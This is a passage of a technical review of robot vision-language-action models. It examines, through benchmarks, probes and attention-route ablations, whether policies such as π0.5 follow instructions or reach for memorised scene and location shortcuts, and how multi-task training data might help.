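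The same problem affects LIBERO-CF. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials but completed the task in only 34.4%. Much of the difference is probably due to a lack of skill, since many of the requests involved objects that had only been part of the background in training. Touching is also a lenient criterion, because a robot can brush against an object on its way to another. The comparison with the trained task is more useful than either number alone, because it helps distinguish a robot that attempts the request and drops the object from one that puts away the wrong object.

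In tests on a real arm, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one task in each scene and, in most scenes, a single demonstration of each of two others. They asked for each task ten times. In a scene with three identical cups in a row, most of the demonstrations showed the robot picking up the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, it went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. With three drink cans that differed only in their labels, it went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials, although most of its demonstrations were with the Coke can. The robot evidently had less trouble with names than with "left" and "right", which fits the weak spatial results in InstructMove.

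Some of the robot's mistakes came from confusing two places it had hardly practised with, not from habit. In a scene with corn cans on the table, on a plate and in a bowl, it had been trained to take the can on the table. When told to take the one in the bowl, it went for the one on the plate in half the trials and never for the one on the table. Only a record of which object the robot chose can distinguish such confusion from a scene shortcut.

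In a longer task, the demonstrations showed the robot arm putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot often failed to stop there and added the banana too.

These trials are few, and most of the other evidence comes from simulation. Zhao and colleagues say they haven't yet established whether scores or rankings in their simulator predict those on real robots. They did find that simulated demonstrations help with real objects. On a real robot with at least five similar-looking distractors, π0.5 reached the right object in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations, and in 34 of 50 when 2,000 simulated demonstrations were added. It lifted the object in 11 trials without the simulated demonstrations and 18 with them, so it often failed to pick up objects it had correctly identified.

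These results are also limited because nearly all of them come from modest-sized models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, which can suppress abilities the models had before. None of the tests includes π0.7. Size alone doesn't seem to keep a policy from falling back on visual habits, since X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, touched the requested object in LIBERO-CF far more often than OpenVLA-OFT, with seven billion.

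Fang and colleagues argue that it is fair to fine-tune a policy on one task per scene and then ask for another, because people will use these models that way. An owner can demonstrate a few tasks but can't foresee every request, and large-scale pretraining is supposed to cover the rest. It partly did in one of their real scenes, where π0.5 picked up a Rubik's cube in five of ten trials without any demonstrations of that task. In four of the five failures, it performed a task it had already been trained on instead.

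## What happens to the instruction inside the model

If someone asks a robot for the milk and it picks up the ketchup, the network may have lost the word "milk", kept it without using it to control the movement, or used it in the wrong way. The mistake looks the same from outside in all three cases, so researchers have to measure or alter the network's internal activity to tell them apart.

### The name of the object survives

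Jiang and colleagues used *linear probes* to test whether the requested object could be identified from the numbers inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The researchers requested each of the six objects in each of the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite, which gave 60 combinations of scene and request. For each combination, they averaged the numbers for the instruction's tokens at a given layer. They then trained a probe on some of the combinations and tested it on the rest.

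The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning, and again with 36 combinations on a real robot. Both networks still contained the right name, but the policies mostly chose the scene's usual object when asked for another.

This is easy to achieve, however, because all 60 sentences have the same form and differ only in the object's name, and the probe works on the tokens of that sentence. It could succeed even if no other part of the network ever attended to those tokens. A probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the policy uses the information or connects the word "milk" with the carton in the picture.

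Other probes also identified the scene almost perfectly from the same tokens. This is more surprising because the same instruction occurs in several scenes, so its tokens must also contain information from the images.

The instruction clearly affects the movement each model predicts. The researchers tested this by using each model's own output step to convert intermediate results from its action layers into movements. They changed only the instruction and kept the images and starting noise the same. In all four policies, a random sentence generally changed the predicted movement most, a request for another visible object changed it less, and a request for something that wasn't in the scene changed it least. These results come from one recorded episode per policy, and they measure the size of the change but not its direction. An arm asked for the milk could reach for the ketchup slightly differently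 without getting any closer to the milk.

### How much the words contribute

Perhaps the words affect the movement too weakly to outweigh the images. Jiang and colleagues estimated their weight from the attention in the action expert. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a token with a large weight may pass on very little. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by the list of numbers that the token passes on, and added up the results over all layers and heads. If c is the total that one token contributes and |c| is its length as a vector, then

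instruction's share = (sum of |c| over the instruction's tokens) / (sum of |c| over all tokens)

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak, but that is debatable for LIBERO. A typical LIBERO instruction has about ten words, while the two cameras supply 512 image tokens. Even if the images accounted for the entire remaining contribution, each instruction word in π0.5 would contribute well over ten times as much as the average image token.

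The shares are also a poor guide to how much the instruction affects behaviour. In LIBERO, the instruction's share in π0.5 varied by only about two points, although the policy follows nearly every new instruction in the Goal suite and few in Object. In RoboTwin 2.0, the benchmark with a two-armed robot, the instruction's share was under 2%, but replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success in the standard scenes from 72.8% to 48.9%.

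Jiang and colleagues also studied how fine-tuning reorganises the representations of the instruction's tokens. They plotted π0.5's 60 combinations so that those with similar representations lay close together. Before fine-tuning, combinations with the same requested object clustered together. After fine-tuning, they still did in the first layer, but in the middle layers the combinations were mostly grouped by scene.

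To measure this, they split the representations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene and the requested object explain. Suppose the scene alone explains 30%, the object alone 60%, and both together 85%. The scene's unique contribution is then 25 percentage points (85 − 60), and the object's is 55 (85 − 30). After fine-tuning, the scene's unique contribution rose and the object's fell in all 12 components, at every layer analysed from the second onward.

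One would expect this of a policy that falls back on the scene, but it would also happen in a policy that works properly. Milk stands in a different spot in each scene, so a network that connects the word with the carton has to mix information about the scene into its representation of the word. A comparison with a policy fine-tuned on several tasks per scene would be more informative. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the reorganisation causes the failures.

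### Scene shortcut or instruction shortcut

A robot that goes for the wrong object may still be using the instruction. In the recordings for LIBERO's Object suite, the robot fetches each object from the same place every time, and there are only two such places. A policy can therefore learn to associate the word "milk" with a spot on the table. It takes an *instruction shortcut* when it uses the words to recall a memorised movement or place instead of finding the named object's current position.

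Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, devised a way to tell this from a scene shortcut. They tested six VLAs in five Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other they left the scene alone and requested a different object, choosing scenes in which that object stood away from its training place. The possible explanations predict different results:

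| What guides the arm | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Goes to the old place | Goes to the usual target's place |
| Instruction shortcut | Goes to the old place | Goes where the requested object stood in its own recordings |
| Grounding | Goes to the object | Goes to the object |

Each policy had 100 or 200 episodes per test:

| Policy | Object moved: old place | Object moved: the object | New request: usual target's place | New request: requested object's training place | New request: the object |
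|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

(The rows don't always add up to 100% because the gripper sometimes closed elsewhere.)

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA took the scene shortcut, so the new request had little or no effect on what they did. In the three π models, the request usually determined where the arm went, but the arm went to a memorized location that now held a different object.

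A model that relies on a shortcut can easily appear to follow instructions. In another test, with different wording, Zhang and colleagues asked π0 for a new object in each of the ten Object scenes. It reached the requested alphabet soup in all 50 trials of one scene but never reached the requested object in the other nine. Presumably the soup happened to be in the same place as in training.

The same doubt applies to the good results in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the objects stand roughly where they stood in the recordings. OpenVLA-OFT followed 97% of new instructions there. Zhang and colleagues kept the instructions and moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to new positions, leaving their old places empty. These are the shares of trials in which the gripper first closed on the right object:

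| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

When the objects were in their original places, all four policies found them every time. So OpenVLA-OFT seems to follow instructions in Goal largely by choosing among ten memorised movements. The π models do better when objects are moved slightly, perhaps because the camera images help them adjust the last part of a reach. In π0.5, the action tokens attend less to the object the farther it is from the gripper. These corrections can improve a grasp, but they can't redirect an arm that is already heading for the wrong part of the table.

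Words in an instruction can also trigger a direction of movement that the model learned in training. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task in which a robot has to choose between two objects. In training, "red" went with a downward movement. For the test, the researchers put the red object at the top and the blue one at the bottom, so that the learned movement led to the wrong object. GR00T N1.6, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model, chose correctly in 5% of trials with "red" and 5% with "blue", compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

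The policy chooses the wrong object almost every time, whether the instruction says "red" or "blue". If it ignored the word and always went for the upper object, it would be right every time with "red" and wrong every time with "blue". Instead, the arm almost always goes down for "red" and up for "blue", so the word must determine the direction. The study attributes such failures to the small VLMs and low-resolution images that robots need to react quickly. Poor vision could explain guessing, but it can't by itself explain such consistent errors.

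The other two policies in the test behaved differently. Being-H0.5 leaned towards the upper object and was right in 95% of trials with "red" and 45% with "blue". π0.5 was right in 70% with "red" and 35% with "blue", and often stopped early. The researchers suggest that the remembered movement and the image pushed the arm in opposite directions and cancelled out, but they did not test this. When they trained π0.5 on a real arm with 100 demonstrations and then moved an object, it grasped at a remembered position instead of at the object.

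### Whether the policy can still find the object

When the requested object had swapped places with another in the Object scenes, π0.5 was the only one of the six policies that ever reached it, so it may still connect a name with an object's current position. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured *name attention*, which is how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to the part of the image that shows the object. They divided this by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means no preference.

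The first test used PaliGemma, the VLM inside all three π models. When a wine bottle was moved, PaliGemma's name attention moved with it. The same happened in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. Averaged over nine moved objects, name attention was 6.38 in π0.5, 1.23 in π0-FAST and 0.79 in π0. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5's attention to the same part of the image was only 1.30, so the name drew the attention there.

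The difference existed before the models were trained on LIBERO. The general version of π0.5 still had PaliGemma's ability, while the general versions of π0 and π0-FAST had lost it during pretraining on robot data. One plausible reason is that π0.5's developers mixed other kinds of data into its pretraining, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Name attention in π0.5 works better for some objects than others. When Zhang and colleagues looked closely at five objects, it picked out the right one in every frame for alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, but in none for barbecue sauce. Jiang and colleagues had illustrated the opposite conclusion with an example from π0.5 in which they changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, and the name's attention stayed on the tomato sauce. Barbecue sauce is the only one of the five objects for which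 Zhang and colleagues found the same failure, so the example is weak evidence about π0.5 in general.

### Cutting one route at a time

In π0.5, the attention tied to an object's name follows the object when it is moved, but the arm still mostly goes to the old place. The policy may locate the object without using that location, or it may use the location but have something else override it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking connections inside the network.

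Tokens exchange information only through attention, so the instruction can reach the movement in π0.5 in two ways:

- By the *image route*, the image tokens attend to the words, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens.
- By the *direct route*, the action tokens attend to the words themselves.

The researchers could close either route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction. Closing the image route should make the arm reach fewer moved objects if π0.5 uses its information about the object's position, and should make no difference if it doesn't. If the direct route pulls the arm towards the object's old place, closing that route should make the arm reach more moved objects.

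They ran 200 episodes with a moved object for each condition. To be safe, they didn't count a grasp of the requested object if it now stood where other objects had stood as targets in training, because a shortcut could have led the arm there. This strict count applies only to the first column of numbers:

| Route closed | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
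| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Closing the image route eliminated the successful reaches, so π0.5 does use the object position it finds. Closing the direct route more than doubled them, so that route was pulling the arm away from the object. The same instruction therefore has two opposing effects, and the pull away from the object is usually stronger. A second run, which partly overlapped with the first, gave 35 successful reaches in 250 episodes with neither route closed, none with the image route closed, and 71 with the direct route closed.

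With both routes closed, the action tokens receive nothing from the instruction. In 160 of 200 episodes, the arm still went to one of the two places where the suite's targets always appear, which suggests how strong the visual prior is without the instruction.

Attention maps would have missed the most important result here. Closing the direct route hardly changed the action tokens' attention to the moved object, which was 1.04 times its earlier value in the typical episode, yet the number of reaches rose from 29 to 64. An attention map shows where a network gets information, but the rest of the network may not use that information or may outweigh it. The map is also only observational, so a correlation between attention and behaviour doesn't establish that one causes the other. Each cut changes a single route and keeps the scene, request, starting position and noise the same, so any consistent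 change in behaviour must come from the cut.

The network never trained with these connections missing, so cutting them might simply damage it. Damage could explain a drop to zero, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 29 to 64. With the image route closed, π0.5 also still reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes when the object was in its original place.

With the direct route blocked, the network still made 199 of 200 reaches in the original scenes. This explains why ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. As long as the object is in its usual place, finding it and remembering where it belongs lead to the same movement, so training doesn't favor either route.

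The direct route from the instruction to the action tokens evidently carries information about where to move the arm. Zhang and colleagues let the image tokens attend to the normal request for orange juice but gave the action tokens the instruction for another object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the arm went to the place where that object had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens received the normal request or no instruction.

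The researchers also tried closing each route for the object's name only. This was enough to eliminate reaches on the image route, but it changed almost nothing on the direct route (30 reaches compared with 29). The other words probably also carry information about the object, because the instruction's tokens have already attended to one another by then.

The same routes function differently in π0. Closing the direct route left 198 of 200 grasps at the old place, but closing the image route moved 72 of 200 to the other of the suite's two target places, so π0's memory of the place seems to travel through the image tokens. A policy that relies on the image route therefore hasn't necessarily found the object, since the network may have learned to send a remembered place along that route.

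Even π0.5 failed to reach most moved objects with the direct route closed, so Zhang and colleagues developed Pathway-Separated Guidance, a run-time correction that also strengthens the image route.

### Comparing other interventions

*VLA-Trace*, by Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), also blocked attention routes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that removing the action expert's direct access to the instruction has little effect on success in the original LIBERO tasks, while disrupting the exchange between words and images can do far more harm. The results with moved objects show that a connection can contribute almost nothing to success in familiar scenes and still cause errors in others.

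Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) also provide independent support for the image route in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*. They copied π0.5's image tokens from a run with one instruction into a run with another. As Zhang and colleagues report, this could redirect the arm to the other target. Swann and colleagues also found information about the target's location in some of the text tokens, so the direct route may carry some knowledge of the current scene along with the memorised place.

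Grant and colleagues recorded the activity in π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote it into the network at every step of a different task in a different scene. The arm followed the recorded task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the model was receiving the second task's instruction and camera images.

When the experiment was repeated on a real arm, the recorded activity made the arm do the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. When the original object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 trials, whether the wrong block was there or nothing was.

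Grant and colleagues conclude that the activity represents a movement tied to fixed coordinates and not a general idea of the task. This is convincing for the part of the network they overwrote. But in π0.5 they replaced the activity for the whole action chunk in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network. The network has nearly finished computing the movement by then, so it would be surprising if the arm did anything other than the movement encoded in the replacement activity. The result shows what the network has computed by that stage, but not whether the scene or the instruction selected the movement.

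The effect was also much weaker in other models. The score compares the arm's movement with the recorded task and with the requested one, so 50% means neither dominates. SmolVLA scored 52.1% and GR00T N1.5 scored 57.0%.

The researchers also tested an earlier stage. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of Goal trials and 22% of Object trials. When they kept the instruction empty but inserted the VLM's activity from a run with the proper instruction, success rose to 80% and 70%. So the VLM's activity carries much of the information the action expert needs to do the right task.

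Grant and colleagues infer from their experiments that the scene determines the movement and that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous. Their results for π0.5 fit this poorly. Each Object scene has one usual task, so it is not ambiguous, yet an empty instruction cut π0.5's success there from 92% to 22%. The inference fits OpenVLA-OFT better, because that model hardly needs the instruction in those scenes. For the π models, the results of Zhang and colleagues are a better guide, because they tested new requests, where the scene and the instruction can point to different places.

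### Conflicting results for π0.5

Jiang and colleagues found that when π0.5 is asked for a different object from the scene's usual target, it mostly goes for the usual target anyway, which suggests that it uses the scene as a shortcut for choosing what to reach for. Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly goes to where the requested object was during training. Both teams used LIBERO's Object scenes and instructions with the same sentence structure.

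| | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | All ten scenes, five other objects in each | Five scenes, one other object in each |
| Version of π0.5 | One fine-tuned on all of LIBERO | The publicly released LIBERO version |
| What they recorded | The object that the arm clearly headed for | The place where the gripper first closed |
| Usual target | 86.5% | 18% |
| Requested object | 13.0% | 1% |
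| Requested object's training place | Not recorded separately | 78.5% |

The choice of requests explains part of the difference. The ten objects share only two training places. In each of Jiang and colleagues' scenes, two of the five other objects have the same training place as the usual target. When the request is for one of those two, both shortcuts send the arm to the same spot, and a grasp there counts as going for the usual target. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the requested object and the usual target have different training places.

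If the trials were spread evenly over the requests, this overlap accounts for at most 40 of the 86.5 points. At least 46.5 points must then come from the 60% of trials in which the shortcuts predict different places, so the arm must have gone for the usual target in at least three quarters of those trials, compared with 18% in Zhang and colleagues' study.

The different measures don't explain much either. Jiang and colleagues' robot passed LIBERO's own check for completing the usual task in 69.5% of trials, and it couldn't have done so by merely closing its gripper near the wrong object.

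The two teams may have used different versions of π0.5 or run it with different settings. Jiang and colleagues say they used public versions of models where these existed and otherwise fine-tuned their own, but they don't specify which they did for π0.5. The objects may matter too, since π0.5 finds some much more reliably than others. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object in all ten Object scenes, π0.5 reached the cream cheese every time. It reached the butter, soup and orange juice in 28% to 50% of trials and never reached the other six objects.

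Evidence from other studies is inconclusive. In Xie and Alanwar's test with new requests in Object scenes, π0.5 did neither the requested task nor the usual one in 42% of trials. An instruction shortcut would produce such results whenever a third object stands in the requested object's training place, but so would clumsy grasping. But Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the usual task in 66.8% of trials with new requests. It completed the requested task in 5.8%, close to the 5.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same test. The two teams may well have tested the same model and seen different shortcuts because they requested different objects. To settle the question, someone would have to run one specified version of π0.5 on all 50 combinations of scene and new request and record where it first grasps in each trial.

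## Training data that pair one scene with several tasks

π0.5 can locate a named object and still reach for a remembered place, because in its training scenes both led to the same movement. Policies that ignore the instruction altogether go uncorrected for the same reason. One remedy is to change the data so that the same camera image appears with several instructions, each with its own correct movement. VQA v2 used the mirror image of this idea when it paired one question with two photographs. Such data have made robots follow instructions much more often in some experiments, but in another the gains almost vanished as the researchers added tasks.

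### Why rewording the instructions is not enough

The instructions in robot datasets are repetitive. Hou and Zhao cite an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets were unique. One easy response is to have a language model reword every instruction in a dozen ways. This can help a robot handle unfamiliar wording, but it doesn't make the robot need the instruction. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without any instructions, and it did almost as well in RoboCasa as one trained with them. Rewording the instructions wouldn't change the images or movements in that policy's training data, so it would do just as well.

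Conditional mutual information gives the same answer. Paraphrases raise the uncertainty about the instruction by the same amount whether or not you know the movement, so the instruction adds no more than before. If all the sentences in a scene are equally common, the values in bits are:

| Recordings in one scene | Uncertainty, knowing the scene | Uncertainty, knowing scene and movement | What the instruction adds |
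|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One task, eight paraphrases | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two tasks, one sentence each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two tasks, four paraphrases each | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the training data include eight ways to say "open the cabinet", the robot can't predict the exact sentence from the image, but it can still predict the task unless the same scene is also paired with another one. Paraphrases probably become more useful once a scene has several tasks, because they make it harder for the network to learn each sentence as a fixed label.

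### New endings for old recordings

Recording every feasible task in every scene would take operators a very long time. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate the extra tasks from recordings that already exist. For a wheeled robot that drives through buildings and parks, the method has five steps:

1. Software splits each recorded drive wherever the robot's heading changes sharply. It gives each piece an *atomic command*: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The boundaries between pieces are the decision points.
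2. The original recordings have no instructions, so a VLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes some that describe the whole drive. It then discards those that don't fit the sequence of atomic commands.
3. At each decision point, the VLM proposes other instructions that the robot could have followed from there, each with a matching atomic command.
4. A small policy, trained only to carry out atomic commands, turns the image and the command into a movement of eight steps.
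5. The new movement becomes an alternative ending to the recording, with the new instruction as its label.

The small policy in step 4 can't easily learn to ignore its commands and act on the picture alone, which is the habit the method is meant to correct. Software computes those commands from the recorded movements, so "turn left" is paired with a left turn whatever the picture shows. The policy still needs the picture to avoid obstacles.

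In one of the researchers' examples, a robot drives straight down a walkway. The VLM proposes two alternatives for the robot, "turn right at the orange table" and "drive along the tables on the left." The same image is then paired with three movements, and only the instruction determines which one the network should produce.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound. Let o be the image, ℓ the instruction, a the movement and ℓ_a the atomic command. Then

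I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓ_a | o) − H(ℓ_a | ℓ, o)

Given the image, the instruction adds at least as much information about the movement as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the atomic command. This holds because the atomic command is a summary of the movement, and a summary can't contain more information about the instruction than the movement does.

Suppose the three instructions on the walkway are equally common and correspond to the commands "go forward", "turn right" and "adjust left". Before the change, the only command was "go forward", so both terms were 0. Afterwards, the uncertainty about the command given only the image is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Each instruction has one command, so the uncertainty given both the image and the instruction is still 0, and the bound is 1.58 bits.

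Vague labels lower the bound. If "drive along the tables on the left" goes with "adjust left" half the time and "go forward" the other half, the uncertainty about the command given the image falls to 1.46 bits, the uncertainty given the instruction rises to 0.33 bits, and the bound drops to 1.13 bits. The best data therefore have many commands per image and one clear command per instruction.

The bound doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If the VLM confused left and right every time, the bound would be just as high, and the robot would learn to turn the wrong way. Glossop and colleagues call the connection between their method and these quantities heuristic. They asked 11 people to judge 440 labels, and these people rated about 60% of the descriptions of real drives and about 70% of the alternatives as fully correct. The VLM named objects well but was less good at relating the movement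 to them, and some of the alternative endings would probably have led to a collision.

### Trials on a wheeled robot and an arm

After filtering, the navigation data contained 16,000 drives with 65,000 instructions and 86,000 alternative movements. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on this data and compared it with the same network trained without the alternatives. They tested each policy on 27 instructions, five times per instruction, in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. Including tests of other methods, they ran 645 trials.

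Glossop and colleagues report an improvement of 27%. Their results for the individual instructions add up to a larger one, from 23 successes in 135 trials (17%) to 68 (50%):

| Kind of instruction | Without alternative endings | With alternative endings |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object ("Move to the orange chair") | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Keep following something ("Move along the white wall") | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
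| Go somewhere relative to an object ("Move to the left of the pole") | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |

The gain in the last row is small partly because of one pillar, where the ordinary policy went to the requested side in all ten trials and the policy trained with the extra data did so in only two. The two sides presumably required different movements, so the ordinary policy must have used the instruction there, even though it mostly ignored instructions elsewhere.

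The researchers also trained a smaller network, without a VLM, on the full data, and it succeeded in 44 trials. The data mattered more than the model, since removing the alternative endings reduced successes by 45 and removing the VLM reduced them by 24.

The method's components did much worse when the researchers used them to drive the robot directly. A VLM chose an atomic command from the current image, the small policy carried it out, and the robot succeeded in 26 trials. A VLM that labels a recording can use images from the whole drive, while one that steers a robot has to choose each command before seeing its result.

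For a robot arm, the team used all 60,000 recordings in the Bridge collection and generated 500,000 alternative instructions and movements. If the original task was "put the corn in the pot" and the scene also contained a plate, an alternative might be "put the corn on the plate". The atomic command is then something like "move the corn to the plate", and the policy that generates the movement has to find the plate. That policy may have visual habits of its own, so the argument about "turn left" is weaker here.

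The two arm policies each attempted six tasks ten times among distracting objects, for 120 trials in all. The reported gain from the extra data is again 27 percentage points, from 19 successes in 60 to 35. But the second policy's results for the six tasks add up to 32, which would make the gain 22 points. Without the distracting objects, the policies succeeded 32 and 35 times out of 60, respectively. The extra data had hardly made the robot more skilful, so most of the gain among distractors probably came from choosing the right object.

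Much of that gain came from one task. Among distractors, the ordinary policy put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials when asked to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when asked. The plate looks like a default destination, although Glossop and colleagues describe the policy as often wavering between options. The policy with the extra data succeeded eight times with the pot, twice with the cloth and four times with the plate, so it followed more requests overall but did worse with the plate.

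### What happens as the tasks multiply

Hou and Zhao tried the remedy in simulation, with new demonstrations in place of generated endings. Their benchmark, LangGap, adds 59 tasks to LIBERO that start from exactly the same scenes as the original ones. They ran π0.5 20 times on each task:

| Change to the original task | Example | Number of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40 | 93.8% |
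| Another object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Another destination | The stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
| The other of two identical objects | The bowl to the right of the plate | 5 | 11.0% |
| A drawer action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination. A simple explanation is that 12 of the 13 destination tasks use scenes from the Spatial suite, where every recording ends with a bowl on the plate, so the destination was the most redundant part of the instruction. However, the researchers counted only successes, and some of the failures may have been clumsy attempts at the right task.

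The results in the Goal kitchen show the limits of pairing one scene with several tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of trials on the ten original tasks there and in 30.0% on nine new ones. The policy needed the instruction to tell the ten original tasks apart, but training on them had not taught it to combine familiar words into a new task.

Hou and Zhao then wrote scripts that demonstrated 16 of the new tasks, about 150 times each, and fine-tuned π0.5 on different selections:

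| Training tasks | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% is not evidence that the policy follows language, because a robot trained on one task can repeat it without the instruction. Hou and Zhao accept that this was memorisation. The 28% is also weak evidence, because if the five new tasks share one scene, as the researchers' account suggests, a policy could reach 20% by always doing the same task.

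The experiment doesn't establish either of their conclusions, that current VLAs have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions and that the original data dilute the new data. Every run except the one with a single task had 200,000 training steps, with eight examples per step, on one consumer graphics card. Including the 40 original tasks raised the number of demonstrations from 300 to about 2,000, so each demonstration received roughly a seventh as much training. The policy trained on 16 new tasks also failed at those tasks, which suggests too little training at least as much as trouble with language. In InstructMove, the same model learned to pick the named object in most unfamiliar scenes.

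The experiment shows that training on a small number of new tasks can fail to improve success on new tasks and can reduce success on the original ones. After training on the 16 new and 40 original tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 20.4% of trials on the full set of 59 new tasks, compared with 21.4% before. Its success rate on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

### Prompts that account for what the robot did

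Physical Intelligence took a broader approach with π0.7. It trained the model on a very large and uneven collection of data, including failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work, and gave each recording a more detailed prompt. Besides the overall task, a prompt can contain:

- the next step, such as "pick up the peeler"
- the speed, given as the length of the recording
- a quality score from 1 to 5
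- a note on whether the robot is making a mistake
- up to three goal images, which show how the scene should look a little later.

Naming the steps turns one long recording of "clean the kitchen" into many short pieces, each with its own instruction. The notes help when recordings of the same task vary in quality. If some show a careful fold and others a botched one, the same view of a shirt leads to different movements, and the instruction "fold the shirt" doesn't explain the difference. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts, each with and without the notes. Adding more recordings lowered their average quality. Performance still kept improving with the notes, but without them more data could make the model worse.

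The goal images come from a separate model with 14 billion parameters, built on an image generator called BAGEL. It receives the camera images and the next step, and draws the scene as it should look once the step is complete. It draws a new image whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. Part of the language interpretation is therefore done by a network that has learned from images and videos on the web. The policy then has to predict which movement leads from the current view to the drawn one.

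Following a goal image is so much easier to learn that the developers included goal images in only a quarter of the training examples. They left out the step in 30% of those examples, and the notes on speed, quality and mistakes in 15% of all examples.

### Asking for the opposite of the habit

In two of the tests on π0.7, the robot has to go against a pattern in its data. In the recordings, robots clear a table by putting rubbish in the trash and dishes in a bin for dirty crockery. In the first test, the robot has to put the dishes in the trash and the rubbish in the crockery bin. In other recordings, robots move food from the fridge to the microwave. In the second test, the robot has to move food from the microwave to the fridge, a task for which the company had collected no data.

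Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both. They found that goal images were critical for success on the trip from the microwave to the fridge. Their bar charts show average progress without exact values. Progress includes partial credit, so the scores depend on how each test awards points.

The sorting test has 12 objects, seven of them dishes or cutlery, and gives a point for each object placed in the requested bin. A robot that sorted them the usual way would score zero. One that dropped everything in the trash would score 7/12, or 58%, so only a higher score shows that a robot reversed the rule for both kinds of object. The fridge test gives four of its six points for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could score 67% without touching the plate.

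It is also unclear whether the data or the prompts made the difference. π0.7 has more varied data and richer prompts than its predecessors, and the paper's experiments on removing parts of the method cover other tasks. With so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the model. The company did not deliberately collect demonstrations of loading an air fryer, but after a long search Ai and colleagues found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with related data from an outside collection. The training data may also include a reversed trip to the fridge.

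Google DeepMind and NVIDIA publish scores for unfamiliar or reworded instructions, but these don't test whether a robot can break a habit, because a robot can do well on new instructions if nothing in the scene prompts it to do another task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The page for the company's earlier model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, gives a progress score of 0.76 for new instructions and 0.83 for familiar conditions.

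NVIDIA ranks general-purpose robot systems on 120 tasks and compares their results when the instructions are more or less specific. The leader, AMP1, is an agent based on a language model and succeeds in 86.0% of trials. The best VLA, BiMind v0.5, succeeds in 49.2%. Changing how specific the instructions are tests whether a system can work out what a vague request means, but the correct task stays the same.

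### How many tasks a scene needs

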